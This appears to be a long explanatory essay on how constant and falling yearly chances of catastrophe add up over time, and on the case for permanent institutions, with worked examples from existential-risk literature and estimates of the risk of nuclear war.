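# Hazard rates, recurring catastrophic technologies and the case for permanent institutions

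## What is the argument from hazard rates to permanent institutions?

A technology with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 63% chance of causing one within a century. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all hundred years is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. The chance of catastrophe rises to 87% over two centuries and above 99% over five. A safer technology only delays the result. At 0.1% a year, the chance reaches 63% after a thousand years.

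Some people conclude from calculations like these that we need a permanent institution. They reason that if a danger never goes away, and any constant risk is eventually fatal, then whatever limits the danger can never stop working. In the most ambitious version, the institution is a global authority that can stop anyone from building or using the dangerous technology. The argument combines probability with claims about technology and politics, and much of it depends on what its terms mean.

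### Hazard and cumulative risk

The *hazard rate* is the chance that catastrophe strikes in a given period, provided it has not struck before. If the yearly hazard is 1%, anyone who reaches the hundredth year faces the same 1% chance that people faced in the first. Judged from the start, though, the chance that catastrophe will arrive in exactly the hundredth year is only about 0.4%, because it will probably have arrived earlier. Anders Sandberg notes in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* that under a constant hazard, the expected remaining lifetime never changes. A civilisation that had already lasted ten thousand years at 1% a year would last another hundred on average, the same as at the start.

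*Cumulative risk* is the sum of the hazard over all periods. If $H(T)$ is the sum up to time $T$, the chance of surviving that long is $e^{-H(T)}$. A hundred years at 1% a year give a sum of 1 and a survival chance of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37 as before. The formula also works when the hazard changes from year to year. Survival depends only on the total, so a century at 1% a year is as risky as a thousand years at 0.1%.

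A *state risk* accrues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. If nobody tries to deflect asteroids, for example, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. A *transition risk* comes from passing through a change, however long the change takes. The usual example is the first creation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which uses the asteroid example, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On a graph of the probability of survival over time, a state risk appears as a continuing decline and a transition risk as a sudden drop. A transition with a 10% chance of ruin multiplies the probability of survival by 0.9 whether it happens next year or in three centuries, as long as the later hazard stays the same.

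The compounding in the opening calculation therefore applies to state risk. Extending it to a transition requires a further assumption, for instance that many groups could attempt the same dangerous step year after year.

### Catastrophes that end the process

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, lists three forms it could take, which are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Such an event can happen only once. After a *recoverable catastrophe*, however large, civilisation continues and can change its institutions. For example, Ord said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020) that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and perhaps one in ten worldwide,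 but civilisation did not collapse.

The arithmetic leads to eventual ruin only if a catastrophe ends the process. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) applies the same equations to hard drives, species and civilisations, and assumes from the start that non-survival is permanent. Without that assumption, a 1% yearly hazard means about ten catastrophes in a thousand years, each leaving survivors who can ask what went wrong. Ord made a similar point in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. He argued that people have done well by trial and error because failure supplies both the data and the political will to change, but that an existential catastrophe supplies neither because there is no chance to try again.

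Sandberg's simplest model connects the rate of disasters to the risk of extinction. Disasters arrive at some average rate, and a small share of them are big enough to kill everyone. The existential hazard is the rate multiplied by that share. If a disaster struck every fifty years on average and one in two hundred killed everyone, the existential hazard would be 1 in 10,000 a year. Over a thousand years, humanity would face roughly twenty disasters and about a 10% risk of extinction.

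The two kinds of number are easy to confuse, partly because authors use different thresholds for catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom defines "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He sets the threshold that low because he thinks disasters well short of extinction could justify drastic measures. A 1% yearly chance of devastation in his sense is therefore not the same as a 1% yearly chance of extinction.

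### Permanent and temporary institutions

A *permanent institution* is a body with no end date and no ordinary procedure for ending it. A *temporary institution* ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met, unless someone renews it.

Legal wording can make a temporary institution look permanent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would halt progress towards superintelligence. One article gives the treaty "unlimited duration", the same phrase used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the drafters intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One possible condition they list for lifting it is a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which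 means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

A temporary measure can also outlast its intended term. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a lasting plan to close every plant. Matthew Barnett uses this case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* to argue that a pause on AI could do the same. He calls a pause "indefinite" if it has no fixed, predictable expiry, even if it does not last for ever.

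### The four steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A dangerous technology, once possible, carries a positive hazard.
2. A positive hazard that does not fall makes ruin nearly certain over a long enough time.
3. Only standing enforcement can drive the hazard close enough to zero.
4. So the enforcing institution must be permanent.

Step 2 is a mathematical claim. Eubanks states the simple case: if the yearly chance of survival is constant and below one, the chance of surviving forever is zero. A rising hazard has the same result. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under transformative AI, consumption grows exponentially while the extinction hazard rises only linearly, and eventual extinction is still certain. The step needs the qualification "that does not fall" because a hazard that falls fast enough leaves a nonzero chance of surviving forever.

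Step 1 is a claim about the world that rests largely on the persistence of knowledge. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent", and his vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would, by default, almost certainly bring devastation. He describes a period of vulnerability that opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction. It closes when people can afford adequate protection, or when technology regresses so far that the method is no longer feasible. If neither happens, the world is "permanently vulnerable". The four-step argument needs something close to permanent vulnerability, because a danger that ends by itself after fifty years gives no reason to guard against it for five thousand.

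Step 3 is also a claim about the world, specifically about what governments and other people can do. It rules out the alternatives of better defences, wiser publics, and agreements that states renew when they see fit. Much of the material for it comes from Bostrom, who argues that two capacities together would stabilise most vulnerabilities: policing good enough to intercept anybody preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every state comply. He expressly leaves open whether the arguments for building them outweigh the arguments against.

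The *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains while an institution is working as intended. How low it must be depends on how long people want humanity to last. Ord estimates that a typical species lasts about a million years. To keep the total risk over that period near 1%, the residual hazard would have to average about one in a hundred million a year.

The move to step 4 depends on what happens when enforcement stops. A *lapse* is the end or breakdown of enforcement while the danger it held back still exists. Suppose an institution cuts a 1% yearly hazard to 0.01%. If it works for a full century, the total risk is about 1%. If it lapses halfway through and the old hazard returns, the total risk is about 40%, nearly all of it from the second fifty years. For someone who accepts steps 1 to 3, giving the institution an end date therefore means planning a lapse.

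### Existential security

Ord calls the goal *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, so that the total risk over all time is small. He thinks reaching zero risk is impossible and trying to may be counterproductive. But he would consider a steady risk of 1% a century too high, because humanity would then last only another hundred centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already existed.

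*The Precipice* distinguishes preserving humanity's potential from protecting it. Preserving it means escaping immediate danger, which Ord compares to fighting the latest fire. Protecting it means building lasting safeguards, which he compares to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. A crash programme against one weapon might greatly reduce the immediate danger but add almost nothing to the lasting safeguards.

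Lasting safeguards resemble step 4, and Ord thinks managing existential risk will take significant new institutions. But the examples he gave Fitch were modest: ombudspersons for future generations, perhaps with reserved seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he recommended against trying to slow technological progress and put his hope in institutions that help countries cooperate when each alone has reason to race ahead.

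He also believes that the present few centuries are probably the most dangerous humanity will ever face. He argues that natural risks must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, or humanity would probably not have survived 2,000 centuries of them. At 1% a century, the odds of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. Nuclear weapons then raised the risk above that natural level. The *time of perils* hypothesis makes the further claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Anyone who holds it can accept the mathematics of step 2 and deny that the hazard stays high.

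### Three meanings of "permanent"

"Permanent" in step 4 could mean at least three things. The weakest demand is for a function that someone must always perform, such as watching for asteroids, where one observatory can close and another take over. A stronger demand is for an organisation that lasts for centuries, with its own charter, staff and powers. The strongest is for an authority that nobody can remove, whatever it does.

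Bostrom is referring to the last of these when he warns that a world government, once captured by a bad ideology or a special interest, might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way. *Misrule* is lasting abuse or serious error by the institution itself that outsiders can no longer correct. At its worst, misrule would itself be an existential catastrophe, the "world in chains" that Ord described to Fitch.

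The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted shows that an institution can meet some of these demands without meeting others. The treaty's Executive Council can amend the terms by consensus. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first disable its large clusters of AI chips or hand them over to approved control. After it leaves, other states may still act against it, with military force as a last resort, if credible evidence shows it working towards superintelligence. Prevention can therefore continue after a state's membership ends.

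People now make the argument about advanced AI because loss of control to a superintelligence could be irreversible, and building one may take less and less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that trend held, it would fall nearly sixty-thousandfold over a decade, so a ban would have to cover ever smaller machines. The choice between a permanent and a temporary body may also come early. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build human-level AI could become a de facto world government, and favours governing it under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years.

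## How fast must the hazard fall for long-run survival?

Step 2 of the argument does not apply to a hazard that falls fast enough, but many falling hazards still make ruin certain. An exact threshold separates the two cases, and a permanent institution does not guarantee that the hazard will fall fast enough.

### Survival as a product

Let $h_n$ be the hazard in century $n$. The chance of surviving $N$ centuries is then

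$$S_N = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_N) = \prod_{n=1}^{N}(1-h_n).$$

The formula $e^{-H(T)}$ comes from the same product, taken over very short intervals. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a statistics paper about the risk of falls, gives the derivation. The chance of surviving a short interval $\Delta t$ is about $1-h(t)\Delta t$. For small $x$, the logarithm of $1-x$ is very nearly $-x$, so the logarithm of the whole product is minus the sum of all the terms $h(t)\Delta t$. As the intervals shrink, the sum becomes an integral:

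$$S(T) = e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}.$$

When time is counted in whole centuries, adding up the hazards is slightly inaccurate. For a hundred centuries at 1% each, multiplying the survival chances gives 36.6%, while adding the hazards gives $e^{-1}$, or 36.8%. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, gives the exact version, which adds up $-\ln(1-h_n)$ instead of $h_n$. A 1% hazard then counts as 0.01005, a negligible difference, but a 20% hazard counts as 0.223 and a 50% hazard as 0.693.

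A transition risk does not build up over time, so it needs its own factor. In the general formula in *The Statistical Compass* (2026), an exponential term covers the continuous hazard, and each sudden jump in risk multiplies survival by one minus its size. If transition $j$ carries a chance $w_j$ of ruin, then

$$S(T) = e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}\prod_j (1-w_j),$$

where the product covers every transition that humanity goes through before time $T$.

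### The finite-sum condition

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is the limit of $S_N$ as $N$ grows without bound. Provided no single hazard equals 1, this limit is above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite number. Balázs, in *A product-sum lemma*, proves the result for hazards that shrink towards zero. (If they do not shrink towards zero, their sum is infinite anyway.)

One half of the proof uses the fact that $1-x$ is never more than $e^{-x}$, so the product of the terms $1-h_n$ is never more than $e^{-\sum h_n}$. If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the probability of survival goes to zero.

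For the other half, suppose the sum is finite. Then there is some century $M$ after which the remaining hazards sum to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so a civilization that survives through century $M$ has a better than even chance of lasting forever. The chance of surviving that long is above zero, because it is a product of finitely many positive survival chances.

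The same situation arises in medicine when some patients will never relapse, and statisticians call their share the "cure fraction". In economics, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that survival is possible only if the cumulative risk of human-made catastrophe is finite, which it describes as the world being on track to grow ever safer. The model excludes natural disasters, so "survival" means that humanity eventually dies of something like an asteroid and not of its own technology.

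### Four hazards compared

The four examples below show how fast the hazard must fall to allow long-run survival. The second is Ord's example from *The Precipice*, in which the hazard starts at 1% a century and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%.

| Hazard in century $n$ | Sum of all hazards | Survival, 100 centuries | Survival, 1,000 centuries | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
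| 1% always | infinite | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1%, shrinking by a tenth each century | 0.1 | 90.46% | 90.46% | 90.46% |
| $1/(n+1)$ | infinite | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| $1/(n+1)^2$ | 0.645 | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

In Ord's example, about nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first 22 centuries, and by the hundredth century the hazard is below one in three million. A civilization that survives the first ten centuries has a 96.6% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

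The third hazard is the important one, because it falls to zero and ruin is still certain. It is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. The chances of survival are therefore 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and when they are multiplied together nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

After 99 centuries the chance of having survived is 1%, and after 999,999 it is one in a million. The sum of the hazards grows without limit, because the first term is 1/2 and the next two terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on.

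This still brings ruin much more slowly than a constant hazard does. Ord (2023) describes the continuous version in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time often go on lasting. If the hazard at time $t$ is $1/t$, something that has lasted until now has an even chance of lasting as long again. The chance of survival keeps halving, but each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

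Squaring the hazard is enough to change the outcome. With $1/(n+1)^2$, the survival chance in century $n$ is $n(n+2)/(n+1)^2$. Most of the factors cancel again, and the product over $N$ centuries is

$$\frac{N+2}{2(N+1)},$$

which approaches exactly one half. The first century is dangerous, with a hazard of 25%, and the second has a hazard of 11%. But after ten centuries survival is already down to 54.5%, and all the centuries after that take away less than five more percentage points.

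Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough that the total hazard over all time is finite. For hazards that fall as a power of time, $t^{-\alpha}$, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, put the boundary at $\alpha = 1$. The total is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

A small change in how fast the danger grows can push a hazard across that boundary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology multiplies the hazard by $(1+t)^k$ while safety measures multiply it by $(1+t)^{-2}$. If $k$ is 0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of lasting forever is about 14%. If $k$ is 1.5, the total risk is infinite, even though the safety measures are just as good. The hazard falls every year in both cases, so knowing only that it is falling isn't enough to tell them apart.

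### How steep the fall must be

Eubanks compares falling hazards by their "years at risk", the number of years at the starting hazard that would carry the same risk as the entire infinite future. For a hazard that shrinks by a tenth each century, this is about ten centuries. All of future time in Ord's example is therefore about as dangerous as ten centuries at 1%.

For hazards that fall as a power of time, the number of centuries at risk depends on how far the power is above 1. A hazard proportional to $1/n^2$ gives about 1.64 centuries at risk, and one proportional to $1/n^{1.01}$ gives about a hundred. If the $1/n^{1.01}$ hazard started at 1% per century, the chance of surviving forever would be 36%, roughly the same as the chance of surviving a hundred centuries at a constant 1%.

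If the hazard starts at $h_1$ and shrinks by a fraction $d$ each century, the total hazard over all centuries is $h_1/d$. For a hazard that starts at 1%, shrinking by a tenth each century is just about enough for a 90% chance of long-run survival. If it shrank by only a hundredth each century, the total would be 1 and the chance of survival 37%.

A higher starting hazard must fall much faster. If the hazard is now 20% a century, which is in the range of several published estimates, shrinking it by a tenth each century leaves a 12% chance of surviving forever. Shrinking it by about 30% each century gives roughly even odds, and halving it each century gives 65%. No rate of decline could bring the chance above 80%, because that is the chance of surviving the first century.

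### Finite futures and the risk budget

Nothing lasts literally for ever, and over a finite period the sum of the hazards is always finite. A flat hazard can then be good enough if it is very low. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so a 90% chance of surviving them requires

$$(1-h)^{10{,}000} = 0.9,$$

which gives a hazard of about 1 in 95,000 per century. The next table gives the highest constant hazard per century that would meet other targets.

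| Length of future | 50% survival | 90% survival | 99% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 145 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,950 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 995,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 95 million | 1 in 995 million |

To keep the same chance of survival over a future a hundred times longer, the hazard must be a hundred times lower. If people care mainly about the next ten thousand years, a permanent institution that held the hazard at 1 in 1,000 per century would do well. Over a million years, the same hazard would leave a survival chance of only about 1 in 22,000.

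A hazard whose sum is infinite can still be quite safe over a finite period. A hazard that starts at 1% per century and falls as $1/n$, to 0.5% in the second century and 0.33% in the third, has an infinite sum, so ruin is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million centuries is still 87%. For any period that people could plausibly plan for, the size of the total hazard over that period matters more than whether the infinite sum converges.

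Ord's idea of a *risk budget* fits both the finite and the infinite case. In *The Precipice*, he proposes that humanity set a strict limit on the existential risk it will run over its whole future, and treat that limit as a non-renewable resource to share among the generations. A 90% survival target allows a total hazard of $-\ln(0.9)$, or about 0.105. Ten centuries at 1% use up nearly all of it. A single transition with a 10% chance of ruin uses up all of it, so every later hazard would have to be zero. A generation that accepts a risk of one in six, Ord's estimate for this century, exceeds the budget for all generations by about three-quarters.

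Natural disasters count toward the same limit on total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural extinction hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) reports Ord's estimate as 1 in 10,000 a century. At Ord's rate, natural hazards alone would reduce the chance of surviving a million years to 37%. An authority that removed every human-made danger would therefore still miss a 90% target over that period, unless somebody also found ways to deflect asteroids and withstand the largest eruptions.

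In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to reasoning from the whole-future total. He starts from Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom assumes a population of a billion that could last another billion years. His claim holds only if the cut applies to the risk over that entire period, so that the chance of surviving the full billion years is at least one in a hundred million.

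Under a constant hazard, even that small a chance requires a very low risk in each century. Thorstad puts the highest hazard that would allow it at about 1.6 in a million per century, though the exact figure is closer to 1.8 in a million. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, estimate this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so the hazard would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

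The result depends heavily on the hazard being constant. If the hazard starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each century, the chance of surviving forever is 12%, millions of times higher than one in a hundred million, even though the first century is just as dangerous. But Thorstad's second objection is that people alive today can reduce the hazard in this century and perhaps the next few, and have little control over the hazard a million centuries away. A permanent institution is supposed to provide control over that distant hazard.

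### Why a fixed percentage cut only delays ruin

Suppose a permanent institution removes 90% of the hazard in every century and never fails. If the hazards summed to infinity before, they still do, because a tenth of an infinite sum is infinite. Catastrophe is therefore still certain to happen eventually, although the institution delays it greatly.

Thorstad calculates the value of the delay using a simple model in which the hazard per century, $r$, is constant and every century that humanity survives has the same value. The expected number of further centuries is $(1-r)/r$, which is 4 when the hazard is 20%. A permanent, perfectly enforced 90% cut would lower the hazard to 2% and raise the expected number to 49, a gain of 45 centuries. A permanent 10% cut would add only five-ninths of a century.

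In the same model, removing the hazard completely for 45 centuries and then letting it return in full is also worth 45 centuries. A temporary institution could therefore in principle do as well as a permanent one if it were perfect for 4,500 years, though either would be hard to build. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* says that institutions founded now might last for several centuries, but expresses doubt that they or their successors will exist in millions of years. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, repeats this doubt.

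With better enforcement, a permanent 99% cut from the same 20% hazard would be worth 495 centuries, and a 99.9% cut nearly 5,000. The gain is also larger if later centuries are worth more. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the 90% cut is worth about 2,430 times the present century under Thorstad's formula for growing value. Under all of these assumptions, though, the chance of surviving for ever is still zero.

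The same cut does much more if the hazard is already falling. If the hazard starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each century, the sum of the hazards over all centuries is finite, and cutting each one by 90% raises the chance of permanent survival from 12% to 82%. Whether a fixed cut only delays catastrophe or gives a real chance of permanent survival therefore depends on how the hazard would have changed without it. Thorstad doubts that the hazard will fall in this way.

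A freeze on technology has the same problem. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard depends only on the overall level of technology and is never zero. If technology stops advancing, the hazard stays constant and long-run survival becomes impossible, even if continued progress would eventually have made the world safe. They give the example of a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to face the next century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again, and with enough repetitions one of them would end in catastrophe. Their model freezes all technology, including vaccines and other protections, so this argument does not count against every ban. A ban on one dangerous technology could still let protective ones improve.

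A permanent institution can meet the finite-sum condition by itself only if its residual hazard keeps falling. Redundancy is one way to achieve this. Sandberg and Armstrong consider something that survives as long as at least one copy of it does. If each copy has an independent chance $\mu$ of being destroyed in a given period, and survivors replace lost copies before the next, the chance of losing all $N$ copies in the same period is $\mu^N$. If the number of copies is fixed, this chance never falls and all copies are certain to be lost eventually, but if the number grows slowly, the chance can fall fast enough to meet the condition.

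Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time, although some logarithmic rates are too slow. If each copy has an even chance of being destroyed in every period, one sufficient rate would give about 17 copies by the thousandth period and 34 by the millionth. Eubanks considers a faster schedule that adds one copy each year. A collection that starts with a single copy then has a 29% chance of lasting for ever, even if each copy has only a 50% chance of surviving each year.

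Redundancy can also make long-run survival possible when the hazard from a single safeguard falls too slowly. If a lone safeguard fails in century $n$ with chance $1/(n+1)$, ruin is certain. Suppose instead that there are two such safeguards, which fail independently, and that people repair either one when it fails. If catastrophe requires both to fail in the same century, the hazard is $1/(n+1)^2$ and the chance of lasting for ever is one half.

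All of these results assume that failures are independent. Eubanks gives the example of a comet that could destroy every copy at once. If the yearly chance of such an impact never falls, ruin is eventually certain however many copies there are. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared dangers to dominate in practice, including faults in the system for detecting and replacing lost copies. A single global authority is vulnerable to this kind of failure because one error at the centre could disable every part of it.

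### The timing of cuts and transitions

The finite-sum condition concerns the total hazard, which also depends on when people act. Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* plots the chance of survival on a logarithmic scale, where a constant hazard is a straight line sloping down, and a higher hazard makes the slope steeper. Reducing a state risk makes the line less steep from that point on, so an early reduction leaves the chance of survival higher at every later date than an equal reduction made later.

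Suppose the hazard is 1% a century and people can halve it permanently. If they do it now, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 61%. If they wait fifty centuries, it is 47%. To reach 61% after waiting, they would have to eliminate the hazard entirely, because fifty centuries at 1% carry about as much risk as a hundred at 0.5%.

An early cut in the hazard improves long-run survival more than a later one because it lasts longer. If each cut lasted only fifty centuries and the hazard was otherwise constant, the chance of surviving all hundred centuries would be the same whether the cut covered the first half or the second. An early cut of fixed length is better only when the hazard is higher at the start, or when people also care about surviving to intermediate dates.

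On the same plot, a transition risk is a sudden drop, and its date need not affect the chance of long-run survival. If the hazard is a constant 1% a century and one transition carries a 10% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a hundred centuries is 33% whether the transition happens in the tenth century or the ninetieth. Postponing the transition gives humanity more expected time before the danger, but the chance of surviving all hundred centuries improves only if the transition doesn't happen during them.

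Dates do matter if the size of the drop changes with time. Sandberg mentions two possible reasons for such a change, hardware overhang (a surplus of computing power that builds up before a new technology can use it) and the order in which technologies arrive. Dates also matter if the transition lowers the state risk that follows, for instance through better defences. Sandberg would then want the transition sooner, provided that haste does not make it more dangerous.

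The formulas show how much a delay must reduce the risk of a transition to improve the chance of long-run survival. Suppose a transition carries a 10% chance of ruin, but afterwards the state risk falls from 1% to 0.1% a century. Making the transition now gives an 81% chance of surviving a hundred centuries. Waiting fifty centuries gives 52%, and never making it gives 37%. A five-century delay would improve on the 81% only if people used the time to cut the transition risk below about 5.8%.

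Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the point to a series of experiments, each with its own chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If each experiment's risk does not depend on when it is run or how many others are running, doing them sooner does not change the total risk, but stopping before the later ones reduces it.

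## Is a constant chance of catastrophe a fair assumption?

Step 2 of the argument applies only if the hazard doesn't fall. Nuclear deterrence is the natural test case, because people have argued for decades about how often it is likely to fail. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, came to believe that "the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons will destroy nations". James Schlesinger, who held the same office in the 1970s, thought the United States would need deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". They disagree largely about the annual chance of nuclear war. Schlesinger's position is reasonable if that chance is one in a hundred million, but if it is 1%, a child born today has a 57% chance of seeing a nuclear war within an 85-year life.

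Humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such a war could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, but that there is no credible scenario in which nobody survives to repopulate the earth. The estimates below therefore do not measure the risk of extinction. They are used here to test whether a hazard stays constant.

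### Hellman's estimate

In 2008, Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published what appears to be the first quantitative risk analysis of deterrence. He considered only one way for a war to start, a new crisis over Cuba, and split it into four steps. The Stanford course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* explains the method.

Hellman began by counting events that could have set off such a crisis. He found three in fifty years: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6% a year. One of the three led to a crisis, so he multiplied by a third and got one Cuban crisis every fifty years. He then put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%. The last step is the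 chance that the first use grows into full-scale war. For the whole chain, Hellman reported a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5%, which implies another 10% to 50% for the last step:

$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.1\text{ to }0.5) \times (0.1\text{ to }0.5) = 0.0002\text{ to }0.005.$$

He calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war.

The first two factors come from history, although from only three events and one crisis. The third is a judgement, and the people who managed the crisis disagreed widely about it. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in a hundred. Hellman gave less weight to Bundy's estimate because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and paid little attention to the possibility that Soviet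 troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons, which they did.

Hellman later replaced the chain with a simpler argument in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, where he looks for rates that are clearly too high or too low. He thinks 10% a year is too high because deterrence had already lasted 66 years, counting from 1955. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would mean deterrence could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. That period would include about fifteen crises like the Cuban one, at a rate of one every 66 years, and he expects at least one to end in war. That leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, reports that he informally asked about a thousand people about the two limits and that the vast majority agreed.

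The lower limit of 0.1% a year is weaker than it looks. At that rate, the chance of war within a thousand years is 63%, which is roughly what "at least one of fifteen" major crises ending in war would require. The rate implies about a one-in-fifteen chance that a major crises ends in war. Kennedy's odds are far higher, but Bundy's are far lower and would put the risk from such crises at only about 0.015% a year. Much of the 1% estimate therefore depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was.

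Hellman thinks the hazard has varied. He suggests that the worst month of the Cuban crisis accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955 but only 0.13% of the time, which would make it about eighty times as dangerous as an average month. He uses a constant rate because nobody can tell when the next such month will come. This is harmless for many purposes, because if dangerous years arrive at random and the pattern stays the same, the chance of long-run survival depends only on the average hazard.

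But the annual chance of catastrophe may change. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette and judges that the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years, but was pulling it once a year during the war in Ukraine. With a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk would have risen from about 1% to about 17%.

### How far to trust the numbers

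Hellman's later estimate is a chapter in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in which Scouras brings together four approaches. The first is historical case study. Andrew Bennett identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. The second is structured questioning of experts, with precautions against bias. The third is probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering method that Hellman adapted, which follows chains of smaller failures. The fourth is complex systems theory, which deals with failures that arise from the interaction of many parts, in this case the nuclear states with their different technologies and safeguards. Scouras concludes that none of the four is sufficient alone.

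Asking experts to estimate the risk has worked badly. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and only 18 of them chose the most popular band, 1% to 9%. Scouras points out that the true probability lies in only one band, so most of the experts must have been wrong.

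*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) may contain the largest collection of close calls. It lists 60 historical incidents, including the actual use of nuclear weapons in the Second World War, and describes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, such as false alarms and the escalation of a conventional war. Baum and colleagues decline to calculate a probability because they would need to know how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that. Some accounts say that the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo in 1962, and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Other accounts say the submarine never came close to firing. The paper cites one group of scholars who think many incidents nearly led to war, and another writer who thinks none has since 1945.

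With so many incidents, small differences in how close each came to nuclear war greatly change the chance of avoiding one. If each of the 59 incidents that did not become nuclear wars had carried a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 55%. At 5% each, it would have been about 5%.

Congress ordered a review of the subject, which the National Academies published as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The review committee found little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and wrote that the policy relevance of an overall risk figure is unclear. It thought risk analysis was more useful for comparing options, such as two ways of protecting a facility, than for estimating the total risk. It could not say whether the overall risk is rising or falling, only that the uncertainty has grown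 in recent decades as powerful technologies have spread and more nuclear states compete.

The nuclear record does not establish step 2, because it shows neither a constant hazard nor a falling one. Baum and colleagues describe a 1989 study that assumed a falling hazard, with the probability of nuclear war declining by a fixed amount each year.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The table shows how likely eighty years without such use would be at various constant hazards.

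| Yearly hazard | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

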